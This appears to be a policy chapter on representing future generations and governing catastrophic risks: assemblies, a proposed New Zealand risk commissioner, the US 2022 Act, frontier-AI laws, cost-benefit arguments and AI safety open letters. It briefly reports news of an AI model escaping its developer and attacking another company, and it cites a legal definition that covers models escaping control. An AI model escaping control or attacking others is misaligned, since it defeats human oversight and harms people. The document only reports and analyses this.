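When John and MacAskill wrote, no government had created a futures assembly, but several had used temporary citizens' assemblies. Ireland set up a 100-member assembly in 2016 to consider abortion, climate change and an ageing population, among other subjects. Its work led to a referendum on removing the constitutional ban on abortion and helped shape the country's Climate Action Plan. Citizens chosen by lot can therefore influence a parliament even on a divisive question. But the Irish members were not representing future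 generations, so their success does not show how well a futures assembly would represent them.

Researchers in Japan have tried representing future generations more directly with a method called Future Design, which the economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo helped develop. Some participants play members of a later generation and negotiate with people speaking for the present. The town of Yahaba has used the method, asking residents to plan as if they were living in 2060.

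John and MacAskill believe that a duty to future people changes how someone behaves, and they cite some evidence from research on Demeny voting, which gives parents extra votes to use on behalf of their children. But parents know the children they vote for, whereas a member of a futures assembly would be acting for strangers and might have to give up a likely benefit, such as a new medicine, to prevent a disaster that would probably not happen anyway. Researchers could test whether a duty changes behavior under those conditions by having participants choose between a guaranteed payment for themselves and a slightly lower chance that all later participants lose everything.

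### A commissioner for extreme risks

*Anticipatory Governance for Preventing and Mitigating Catastrophic and Existential Risks* (2021), by the New Zealand researchers Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, starts with catastrophes, whereas the other proposals start with future generations and treat catastrophe as one of their concerns. Boyd and Wilson point out that New Zealand's pandemic plan had focused on influenza and that decision-makers had not considered border closures and managed quarantine, the measures that worked best against Covid-19. The government also kept a national risk register, reportedly listing 42 risks, which the public could not see.

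One proposal is that an organisation responsible for extreme risks should look ahead, compare all the risks centrally, coordinate the departments involved, stay out of party politics, publish its work, adapt to new knowledge and answer for its results. Ordinary departments struggle to do this because they are busy with daily business and each thinks its own risks are important.

Boyd and Wilson compare eight possible structures, including a Ministry for the Future and a team in the Prime Minister's department. They prefer an independent parliamentary commissioner for extreme risks, working with a select committee of members of parliament. Parliament would guarantee the office's funding in law and choose a commissioner who understood extreme risks. New Zealand already has a similar commissioner for the environment.

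The new commissioner would rank risks by how much expected harm the country could avoid each year, taking account of the cost. Independent experts would look for weaknesses in existing plans. The office would also review major irreversible government decisions and publish reports looking at least 50 years ahead. It could start by helping the heads of government departments with the long-term briefings that a 2020 law requires every three years.

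The commissioner that Boyd and Wilson propose for New Zealand would have few duties beyond catastrophic and existential risks, which is probably the design's greatest strength. Hungary's ombudsman had to deal with complaints about noise, and the Welsh commissioner has seven broad goals to promote. The New Zealand commissioner could not blame such competing duties for neglecting engineered pathogens. But Boyd and Wilson do not list a power to inspect private laboratories or AI companies among the office's functions, and without one the commissioner would depend on what those organizations chose to reveal.

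Boyd and Wilson try to prevent capture by making the office independent of ministers and open to outside review. Experts could still gain too much influence, because the commissioner would rely on a few institutes that study existential risk, and their researchers may share the same assumptions about which dangers matter most. Publishing the calculations would help other scientists challenge them.

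The office would also have to decide how much risk is acceptable. Boyd and Wilson want agreement among everyone with a stake in the decision, including future generations. They suggest finding out what people value through methods such as surveys and citizens' juries, but these can reach only the living. The commissioner could argue for a stricter limit on behalf of people not yet born, but would have to explain why the living should accept it.

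New Zealand could adopt this design more easily than a veto or a new chamber, though Boyd and Wilson admit that governments sometimes seem to ignore the environment commissioner. They also mention a series of reports on risk that stopped after the chief science adviser, Peter Gluckman, left and the government changed. Gluckman would give the task to the Auditor-General. Boyd and Wilson worry that it would get too little attention there, but an established auditor would be harder to abolish than a new commissioner and could start the work sooner.

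A commissioner in a small country could do little to prevent a catastrophe that began abroad. Boyd and Wilson want the office to focus on dangers that might start in New Zealand, and on disasters that the country is unusually well placed to survive, such as a severe pandemic or a nuclear winter. If a pandemic killed almost everyone elsewhere, an island country that had closed its borders in time might have enough survivors to rebuild.

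## Catastrophic-risk laws without a representative of the future

A government can also address a catastrophic risk without appointing anyone to represent future generations, by ordering officials to study the risk or by regulating the companies that create it. The US Congress ordered such a study in 2022. California, New York and Illinois have since regulated the developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Such laws can protect later generations by protecting present voters.

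### The US Act of 2022

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act became law in December 2022. An article in Breaking Defense gave the main argument for it, which was that federal agencies each dealt with their own threats and nobody had ever produced a single assessment of the global catastrophic risks facing the country, or a plan to deal with them.

The original bill in the U.S. Congress would have made the President responsible for the assessment, with help from a committee from across the government. Under the final Act, now part of the U.S. Code's *Domestic Security* title, the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) coordinate it instead. They must involve senior officials from more than a dozen departments and agencies, over which they have much less authority than the President has.

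The Act defines existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". This is narrower than the usual definition, which also includes a permanent collapse of civilisation that some people survive. The Act defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events serious enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", and sets no minimum number of deaths. Its examples include supervolcanoes, asteroid or comet collisions, nuclear war, severe pandemics, abrupt climate change, and accidents or attacks involving emerging technologies.

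The Secretary had a year to send Congress a report and must send another every ten years. Each report has to include:

- expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years, with separate figures for likelihood and consequences
- an analysis of the most worrying threats, including how uncertain the estimates are
- a list of all potential threats, even very unlikely ones
- a forecast of whether the risk will rise or fall significantly in the next ten years, and why
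- proposals for assessing the risk better in future

The American law is ahead of Finland on probabilities, which Finland's Committee for the Future was still asking its government to provide in 2026. The law's 30-year horizon is also far longer than the two-year horizon that Lord Bird complained about in Britain's National Risk Register.

The Act is weaker on what should follow the assessment. It calls for the Secretary to recommend laws that would help officials evaluate the risks, but not specifically for laws that would reduce them. It also requires an annex to federal emergency plans, explaining how the government would meet people's basic needs after a catastrophe, even if critical infrastructure failed for a long time. That could save many lives in a severe pandemic, but it would not stop anyone from making the virus that caused it. The provisions on the assessment and the report do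 not mention future generations.

Homeland Security and FEMA assigned the assessment to a research centre run by RAND, a non-profit research organisation. Van Abel, Yonekura and colleagues (2024) examined six threats, of which AI was the only emerging technology. RAND reported in its newsletter that global catastrophic risk had been increasing and would probably increase further in the coming decade. According to a summary in *Evaluación global de riesgos catastróficos*, from Argentina's national defence university (UNDEF), the risk from asteroids and supervolcanoes was steady or falling, while human activity was raising the other four risks. Governments therefore have some chance of preventing the risks that are growing.

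Pielke (2024), in *Global Existential Risks*, dates the assessment's publication to about the end of October 2024, ten months after the legal deadline. What the government has done with it since is unclear. A presidential election followed within days, and the administration that commissioned the work had less than three months left to act on it. The next report is not due until December 2033. A ten-year interval is suitable for supervolcanoes but far too long for AI. A commissioner for future generations could at least have asked the new administration every year what it was doing about the findings.

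### Laws on frontier AI

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a strict AI safety bill in 2024 and signed a milder one, SB 53, in September 2025 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The law took effect in January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (text in AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). It places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

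SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The definition covers only incidents in which a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

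A catastrophe that killed a tenth of the world's population would kill about 16 million times as many people as this threshold requires. A low threshold is sensible for a regulator, because an incident that kills 60 people may be the only warning of one that could kill millions. But a company could comply while concentrating on the smaller incidents, which are easier to imagine and test for.

A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on each new model by the time of its release. The framework explains how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk and how it reduces that risk. The company must also report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and send it regular summaries of the risks from models used internally. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. An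 earlier version of the bill also required audits from 2030, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly, but the final law does not.

Illinois restored the audits in July 2026, when its governor signed SB 315. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first state law to require them. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same definition of catastrophic risk as California but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. From January 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must have no financial interest in the company. The company then publishes a redacted copy of the report. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

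Both states let a company set its own thresholds for deciding when a model is dangerous. The Illinois auditor mainly checks whether the company has met the law's procedural duties and followed its own framework, so a company with lax standards could pass the audit.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers "systemic risk" from the most capable models, meaning serious effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole that could spread widely. It sets no minimum number of casualties. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it, a tenth of the American figure. The developer of such a model must test it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

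| Law | Harm threshold | Main duties | Largest penalty | Mentions future generations? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents | $1 million per violation | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Same duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | No |
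| EU AI Act | Systemic risk, with no minimum number of casualties | Test models; assess and reduce risks; report incidents | 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Not in its duties for these models |

For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, the maximum European fine would be $300 million, a hundred times the largest Illinois penalty for one violation. Bad publicity may matter more to such a company than the American penalties.

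These laws give officials information that no commissioner for future generations can demand. California can penalise an AI company for hiding an accident, whereas Derek Walker cannot make one reply to him. Both states also protect employees who report a catastrophic danger. A Hungarian ombudsman would have needed the same kind of confidential warning from a virus laboratory. The protection covers only staff whose job is to manage the risk of serious incidents, so an engineer in another team who noticed a problem would have to rely on general whistleblower law.

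The state laws have gaps that a representative might help to fill. Incident reports are exempt from public-records laws, which is reasonable when they could help an attacker, but the exemption leaves outsiders with little more than anonymous annual summaries. The definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, including the armed forces. No official has a duty to ask whether a company's idea of acceptable risk is fair to people born later. An independent representative with access to the confidential reports could ask this without any power over the company.

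Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, suggest focusing on promising measures that need no federal involvement. The state laws fit that advice, but SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, so Congress could undo much of it with a single statute.

### Counting only people alive now

People who think catastrophic-risk laws make a representative of the future unnecessary can draw on an economic argument by the researchers Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley. *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* argues that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies far more US spending on prevention, even if future generations do not matter at all. Its calculation counts only Americans, and in its strictest form only Americans alive today, whereas a posterity impact assessment would add up effects on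 later generations.

They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, several times the usual threshold. The calculation has seven steps.

1. Estimate the risk. Shulman and Thornley take Toby Ord's figures for the next hundred years, which are 10 per cent for an AI catastrophe, 3 per cent for an engineered pandemic and 5 per cent for full-scale nuclear war. The chance of at least one is 1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95), or about 17 per cent. If the risk is constant, that is about 1.85 per cent per decade.
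2. Work out the risk to one person. A catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion out of fewer than 9 billion people, so each American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in one this decade. This is roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.
3. Estimate the cost of prevention. The measures include prototype vaccines, safer laboratories, monitoring waste water for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research. Together they would cost less than $400 billion over ten years.
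4. Estimate the effect. Shulman and Thornley assume that the measures would lower the chance of a catastrophe this decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. With 330 million Americans, this saves about 181,500 lives in expectation.
5. Put a value on those lives. At $7 million each, the lowest figure used by the US Department of Transportation, they are worth $1.27 trillion.
6. Discount the benefit, because it comes later than the cost. At 7 per cent a year for ten years, $1.27 trillion shrinks to $646 billion.
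7. Remove the benefit to people not yet born. About 80 per cent of the years of life saved by preventing a catastrophe in 2035 would go to Americans already alive in 2025, which leaves $517 billion.

The benefit is still larger than the cost. Each American would pay about $1,200 over the decade to reduce their own chance of dying by about 1 in 1,800.

The $7 million is a "value of a statistical life". Economists estimate it from what people pay for safer products, or from the extra wages they accept for dangerous jobs. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, they would together pay $7 million to prevent one expected death.

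### Discounting

Discounting converts a future benefit into its value today. If a benefit B arrives in n years and the yearly discount rate is r, its present value is:

B / (1 + r)^n

The two usual reasons for discounting future benefits are that money the government does not spend now could earn a return elsewhere, and that people prefer to receive good things sooner. US agencies have used rates between 2 and 7 per cent, according to Shulman and Thornley, who chose the highest to make their own test harder. They also assumed that the government pays the whole cost at the start and that the benefit comes only at the end of the decade.

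The choice of rate matters much more over longer periods. This is the present value of a $1 trillion benefit:

| Years until the benefit | At 2% | At 3% | At 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $820 billion | $744 billion | $508 billion |
| 30 | $552 billion | $412 billion | $131 billion |
| 100 | $138 billion | $52 billion | $1.2 billion |

If the value of a life stays the same over time, a 7 per cent discount rate makes saving one life today worth as much as saving nearly 870 lives a century from now. Impatience is hard to accept as a justification, because the people who would die a century from now have not agreed to wait. Shulman and Thornley mostly avoid this dispute by considering only the next ten years.

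*The Paradox of Doom* (2025) gives another reason for discounting future benefits, that humanity may not survive to enjoy them. If the yearly chance of extinction is 1 per cent, there is only about a 60 per cent chance that anyone will be alive in 50 years. Long-term investments, including those in preventing extinction, therefore become less attractive as the danger grows. The paper calls for institutions that make collective decisions more farsighted, but none of its examples (carbon pricing, cooperation on AI safety and weapons treaties) needs a representative of the future.

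### Testing the premises

The assumed reduction of 0.1 percentage points has the least evidence behind it. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a large set of worlds like ours and claiming that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This leaves little room for error, because under their cautious assumptions, and counting only people alive today, the measures are worth $400 billion only if they reduce the risk by at least about 0.08 points.

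Their best guess is a reduction of 0.5 points, which makes the benefits more than five times the cost. With a more typical value for each life and a 3 per cent discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost. But that reduction would remove over a quarter of the decade's total risk, which is a lot to expect from one set of policies.

Ord's estimates may also be too high. If the risk were a tenth as large and the measures removed the same share of it, the cautious estimate of the benefit to people alive today would fall to about $52 billion, far below the cost. The most generous estimate, which includes Americans born later, would still exceed the cost, at about $800 billion. AI is the most speculative part of the risk estimate, but the result does not depend entirely on it. With an AI risk of only 0.1 per cent this century, the combined risk would still be about 0.8 per cent per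 decade. Most of that would come from nuclear war, which the calculation assumes would kill at least 5 billion people. Shulman thinks a nuclear winter is less likely than the research he and Thornley cite suggests, though both still expect deaths in the billions.

Testing all the measures together can hide a bad one. Pandemic measures account for about $300 billion of the $320 billion that Shulman and Thornley itemise, so they need to be worthwhile on their own. The paper has better evidence for these measures. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so reducing the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth about $32 billion a year, while the measures would cost about $30 billion a year. Pandemics this bad have happened about once a century, so the measures would have to prevent one in five. Whether they would is still a guess, but it does not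 depend on estimating the chance of something that has never happened.

The AI measures would cost only about $10 billion over the decade. On the cautious figures, they would pay for themselves if they reduced the risk of catastrophe by about 0.002 points. Even someone who doubts most of Ord's estimate might therefore support them.

*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) rejects cost-benefit analysis for extinction risks because, it argues, extinction is permanent and therefore an effectively infinite harm, which no finite benefit can outweigh. This explains why extinction is worse than an ordinary disaster, but it does not help a government choose between two policies that both carry some chance of extinction. For example, banning a dangerous experiment might delay a vaccine that humanity later needs to survive, in which case banning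 the experiment and allowing it would both have infinite expected harm.

### What this leaves for a representative

Even spending that benefits present voters needs an advocate. The United States spent only about $3 billion on biosecurity in 2019. Shulman and Thornley explain that nearly everyone would benefit from a safer world, but few would benefit enough to spend their own time working for it. Shulman and Thornley hope longtermists will volunteer to do that work. A salaried official, such as Boyd and Wilson's commissioner for extreme risks, would be more dependable and could make the whole case for the spending without mentioning future generations.

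Spending beyond that level is harder to justify to voters. Shulman and Thornley think a government that gave full weight to all future lives would have to raise taxes and cut pensions and medical care for tiny reductions in the risk of extinction, and would soon lose voters' support. They also think the extra spending would achieve little. In their example, an engineered pathogen has a 1 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe. Either safer research or better detection would halve the risk to 0.5 per cent, but doing both would reduce it by only another 0.25 percentage points.

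Refuges are an exception. A small group in a well-equipped shelter might survive a catastrophe and later rebuild civilisation, but the shelter would save so few people now alive that ordinary cost-benefit analysis gives it little value. Shulman and Thornley would therefore also count what citizens are willing to pay for moral aims that do not benefit them. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year each for refuges, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on them.

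A representative could try to increase that willingness to pay. In a survey the paper cites, the share of people who judged extinction uniquely bad, compared with near-extinction, rose from 23 to 50 per cent when researchers asked them to consider the long-term consequences. However, respondents did not have to pay anything, and voters might be less willing to pay taxes to prevent extinction.

If living citizens would pay nothing to protect later generations, the method gives almost no protection against distant dangers. Hardly anyone alive today would benefit from preventing a catastrophe in 2150, and discounting would shrink the benefit to people born later. Present voters could ignore a technology that would become dangerous only then, but a representative of future generations would have a duty to object. Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to promise not to press governments for more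 than living citizens are willing to fund. An official with a legal duty to later generations could hardly make that promise, but could respect its purpose by trying to change voters' minds.

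## How existential-risk and futures researchers work with policy-makers

Commissioners for future generations, safety regulators and finance ministers need advice on what might go wrong, and two groups of researchers offer it. Futures researchers practise foresight, often with help from the public, and develop scenarios without predicting which will happen. Existential-risk researchers estimate how likely each catastrophe is and how bad it would be, then rank the dangers.

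Existential-risk researchers and futures researchers are overlapping groups. For example, *Exploring Futures for the Science of Global Risk* (Beard, Cooke and colleagues, 2023) used a futures exercise to explore where the study of global risk might go. But the two groups would give a minister very different advice.

### Two briefings on AI

If a minister asks whether the government should prepare a way to slow down AI development, a futures researcher might start with four scenarios for 2030 from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes each scenario and gives a historical parallel for it.

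| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly do some tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of human help | The speed of passenger aircraft, which levelled off after 1960 |
| Progress slows | Work as useful assistants, but cannot easily learn new skills | The discovery of antibiotics, which slowed after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Complete many professional tasks on a computer that take people a month | Computer chips, whose power doubled about every two years for five decades |
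| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive work | DNA sequencing, which improved faster and faster from 2000 to 2020 |

The researcher would ask which policies make sense in all four scenarios, and which early signs would show which scenario was unfolding. A plan to slow AI down would be useless if progress stalled but might be essential if it accelerated, so the minister might prepare one anyway if doing so was cheap.

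Futures researchers also consider how a single trend could turn out well or badly. In one scenario in the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures*, the largest models stop improving because the good data on the internet has run out, and people switch to smaller, cheaper ones. By 2029 this has led either to wide access and greater trust, or to cyberattacks and a public backlash. A minister who had worried only about very powerful AI would learn that weaker systems could also cause trouble.

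An existential-risk researcher would start with the likelihood of disaster. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports estimates from a forecasting tournament. Superforecasters, generalists with unusually good forecasting records, put the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 at about 9 per cent and the chance of extinction at 1 per cent. Experts put them at 20 and 6 per cent. These figures cover all causes, so the researcher would next have to estimate how much of the risk comes from AI.

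*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) breaks a danger into the chain of events that leads to harm, so that officials can look for places to intervene. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares the dangers with one another, using a Delphi study of 272 experts. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions in several rounds and see the group's answers between rounds.

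The OECD considers all four scenarios plausible but gives no probabilities, so a minister could plan for the most convenient one. Experts in Finland made a similar criticism of their government's scenarios.

Probabilities make that harder, but the minister may have to choose between forecasters. Bengio and colleagues report a pilot study on whether AI could soon make six years of progress in two. The median AI expert put the chance at 20 per cent, and superforecasters put it at 8 per cent. If the minister had decided to fund the plan only above 10 per cent, it would be funded on the experts' estimate but not on the superforecasters'.

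A precise figure can also hide a mistake in the reasoning behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert's estimate is really the chance of a disaster if the expert's argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a safety study puts the chance that an experiment will cause a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose also that there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the study contains a serious mistake, in which case the true risk is one in 10,000. The chance that the study is wrong and the catastrophe happens is then one in 10 million, a hundred times the study's own figure. A minister should therefore worry more about the quality of the study than about its result.

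The chance that an argument is wrong affects large risk estimates proportionally less than small ones. If an argument puts the risk at 10 per cent but has an even chance of being wrong, and the risk is otherwise 0.1 per cent, the overall risk is about 5 per cent. Ord and colleagues tested their idea on risk estimates for the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, but it applies equally to a laboratory's claim that a virus will almost certainly not escape.

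The two briefings are more useful together. Bengio and colleagues print the OECD's scenarios alongside experts' forecasts, so readers can see both the range of possibilities and some opinion on how likely rapid progress is.

### How researchers reach officials

Researchers can give evidence to parliamentary committees, which invite outside witnesses. For its 2024 report on national strategy, the House of Commons Liaison Committee heard from Derek Walker, his predecessor Sophie Howe and a young campaigner, as well as the Prime Minister and the head of the civil service.

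The School of International Futures (SOIF) had a more influential role, because one of its staff was a specialist adviser to the inquiry. This is close to a secondment, in which an organisation lends someone to a public body. The adviser's job was to find experts abroad, put the committee in touch with young people and explain how governments can build in long-term thinking. The committee proposed publishing a yearly report on long-term trends alongside the King's Speech, which sets out the government's planned laws. It also wanted a way to consult citizens on problems before they became urgent. These ideas closely match SOIF's own, although other witnesses may have suggested them too.

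Governments also commission reports. The UK's Government Office for Science, which advises the Prime Minister and cabinet, asked SOIF how other countries organise foresight. For its report, *Developing foresight ecosystems*, SOIF narrowed a list of 50 countries to eight: Canada, Finland, Malaysia, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. It reviewed the literature, interviewed practitioners and held an international workshop.

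SOIF concluded that, besides good methods, a foresight unit needs to be close to the centre of government and to have trained staff, a regular programme of work and senior officials who want the results. The wider political culture also matters, so a country cannot simply copy Singapore's scenario planning.

The Government Office for Science used these findings to train officials. In *Features of effective systemic foresight in governments around the world* (2021), its futures team promised wider training, advice for individual teams and more written guidance. The office's *A Brief Guide to Futures Thinking and Foresight* (2025) uses exploratory scenarios as its example of a method. Training can influence many decisions that outside researchers never hear about. But an official who learns only to write scenarios may not know how to respond to a one-in-a-thousand chance of a pandemic.

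Governments requested the *International AI Safety Report* at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park. More than 100 experts contributed, and the UK's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat. The report makes no specific policy recommendations. This probably helps governments that disagree about regulation accept the same evidence, but someone else has to turn that evidence into a proposal.

Some researchers and campaigners write policy proposals themselves. In Britain, the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations helped Lord Bird with his bill. Its example inspired a similar campaign in Sweden.

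### The Swedish project

The Swedish campaign came from EA Sweden, part of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. Signe Savén and others on the team describe how they studied institutions abroad and interviewed more than 20 politicians, researchers and campaigners in Sweden. They judged each idea by whether Sweden was likely to adopt it and whether it would last, influence policy, and have enough money and expertise.

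They made five recommendations. Parliament should create a Future Commission, and parliamentarians should form a cross-party network. The government should appoint an ombudsman for future generations, who could investigate and propose laws but not issue binding rulings. Officials and committees should consider future generations throughout lawmaking. Civil society should support politicians who take on long-term problems.

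The team expected the ombudsman to be hard to establish but to last, because Sweden seldom creates ombudsmen and tends to keep the ones it has. Hungary's experience suggests more caution about whether it would last. They expected the network to be easy to set up but perhaps short-lived, and Britain's cross-party group later lapsed when it lost its only employee.

The Future Commission was the most tactical proposal. It would first monitor Sweden's climate law and progress towards the UN's development goals. The team hoped that starting with the climate would attract more allies, and that the commission could later put technological risks on the agenda. This might work, but a commission whose members, staff and supporters focus on the environment could easily remain an environmental body.

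The project's most direct work on a dangerous technology took little time or money. When the team noticed that parliament was about to vote on a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, they and several well-known risk researchers wrote a newspaper article supporting the ban. The team also held a launch event and seminars, and met members of parliament. Their account records no resulting change in Swedish law or policy.

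The team acknowledged that such a project could do harm. Researchers do not always know which policies reduce existential risk, so successful lobbying might make matters worse, and a clumsy campaign could put politicians off the whole subject. The team advised others to consult experts before approaching politicians. They realised that they had underestimated the importance of local politics, and in hindsight would have found out earlier how interested members of parliament were.

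### Does the advice change decisions?

Nobody seems to have measured whether this kind of advice leads ministers to make different decisions. The Government Office for Science commissioned SOIF partly because there was little evidence on the impact of foresight. Most existing case studies covered a single project or unit.

SOIF's study looked at countries that already made extensive use of foresight and identified what they had in common. It did not show that these features made foresight effective, because it did not check whether other countries had the same features but ignored the results of foresight work. SOIF also had an interest in the findings, since it carries out foresight projects for governments.

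The problem persisted after SOIF's report. An OECD working paper (2023) describes an "impact gap" between foresight expertise and its use in policy, and recommends building foresight into the ordinary work of government. This advice on closing the gap is sensible, but it does not measure the effect of doing so.

Existential-risk researchers seem to have little more to show than Sam Hilton's review of his own work for the British cross-party group.

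A government could test fairly cheaply how different briefings affect officials' spending plans by randomly assigning teams to receive scenarios, probabilities or both. Each team would write down what it planned to spend on a problem such as laboratory safety before and after reading its briefing. The test would show which kind of briefing changed plans, but not whether the new plans were better.

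### Whom the warnings about AI are meant to protect

Today, people who warn about AI seldom base their case on future generations. In the summary and introduction to their report, Bengio and colleagues write about fraud, cyberattacks, biological weapons, jobs and loss of control over AI, but do not appeal to people not yet born. Their capability scenarios end in 2030, when nearly everyone alive today will still be living.

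"Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of July 2026, makes a similar argument. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI research. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signatories included senior executives. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the letter does not ask anyone to slow down yet.

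In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprints the full text of an open letter from employees of frontier AI labs. The signatories warn that AI may soon advance "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems" and want "industry, government, and society at large" to have the option of buying time. They hope for a better future but do not mention future generations.

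The danger seemed immediate because news had just broken that an OpenAI model had escaped and attacked another company. Someone who expects a disaster within a few years has little need to mention people born in 2100. Vague wording also makes a letter easier to sign. Mowshowitz thinks the organisers were right not to spell out the full threat, because people could then support preparation without agreeing on how bad things might get. The vague wording also meant that signatories didn't have to accept longtermism.

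Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the letter played down the danger. The signatories open by saying that a better future "is not guaranteed". Soares objected to this wording because experts disagree about whether AI has a small or a very large chance of destroying civilisation. He argued that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, someone would close it immediately. But Soares, too, was mainly describing a threat to people now alive.

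Futures researchers and others asked for a UN envoy in a 2025 letter, SOIF's *A UN Champion for Future Generations Cannot Wait*. The signatories write at length about fairness between generations and governing for the future, but mention neither AI nor engineered pathogens, which might prevent future generations from being born. The other campaign warns about such a technology but does not mention future generations.

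Leaving out future generations may not matter while their interests match those of people now alive, but these could diverge if delaying AI harmed people now alive. Suppose, using invented figures, that pausing AI for ten years would reduce the chance of human extinction from 3 to 2 per cent, but postpone medical advances that would save 10 million lives a year. With a world population of 8 billion, the pause would save about 80 million present lives in expectation and lose about 100 million, so people now alive would do better without it. Anyone who also counted the later generations that extinction would prevent would probably choose the pause. A representative of future generations could make that case, which "Pacing the Frontier" omits.

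### Who decides what counts as a risk?

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who have both worked on existential risk, argue that a narrow group has too much influence over the field. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), they conclude that the field's methods are not yet fit for purpose and might even increase harm. They criticise its definitions, its risk-assessment tools and its treatment of uncertainty. They also worry about the exceptional measures governments might take to prevent a catastrophe.

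Cremer and Kemp mainly criticise what they call the "techno-utopian approach", which combines the beliefs that technology should help people transcend their biological limits, that the best outcome contains the most total well-being, and that the long-run future matters most. On this view, an existential catastrophe is the loss of an enormously valuable future, whether or not anyone dies. In their later version, *Democratising Risk* (2024), they add that most people do not share these values, and that the approach suits elites who are contributing to the risk.

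CAPAS, a centre at Heidelberg University that studies ideas of apocalypse, makes a similar criticism of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which includes anything that permanently and drastically limits the potential of intelligent life. Under that definition, a society's decision never to develop some powerful technology might count as a catastrophe, even if its people lived long and happy lives. A minister who hears that existential risk is 10 per cent should therefore ask what the figure includes. Extinction and the permanent end of civilisation are easier to defend as public concerns, because people with very different values want to avoid both.

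The criticism about money is harder to assess. In *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, Cremer writes that she and Kemp lost friends, collaborators and mentors while preparing the paper. One dispute was over whether funders linked to effective altruism would stop supporting them and their institutions. This shows that people feared losing funding, but not that any funder punished them. Still, researchers who fear losing their grants may keep quiet even if nobody threatens them.

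Researchers, donors and politicians in this field are closely connected. The book edited by Cargill and John came from Longview Philanthropy, which advises major donors. Its contributors include philosophers who argue for longtermism, the coordinator of the British cross-party group and Lord Bird. In her chapter, Cargill argues that a small group of philanthropists can permanently change whom humanity cares about. This is the kind of influence that worries Cremer and Kemp, though a supporter might see it as an inspiring use of money.

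Defenders of the field reply that a community with unusual values may specialise in a neglected problem, as other charities specialise in theirs. This is a good defence of private research, but a weaker one when the same community helps to write a country's laws, because people who do not share its values will have to obey them.

They also respond to the charge of being undemocratic by arguing that a government that considers only living people is itself undemocratic, because it ignores the interests of the far larger number who may live later. This is the usual argument for representing future generations, and it has some force. But it does not entitle any particular group to speak for them, and researchers with a clear vision of the ideal future may be tempted to assume that later generations would share it.

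Another reply is that many of the policies do not depend on the disputed values. Shulman and Thornley's calculation supports spending on pandemics and AI safety for the sake of people alive today. The case made in the *International AI Safety Report* does not depend on the disputed values either. The report's contributors are also much more varied than Cremer and Kemp's criticism would suggest. Some work for institutes that focus on catastrophic or long-term risks. Others include the economist Daron Acemoglu and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who has argued that AI is a normal technology. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers.

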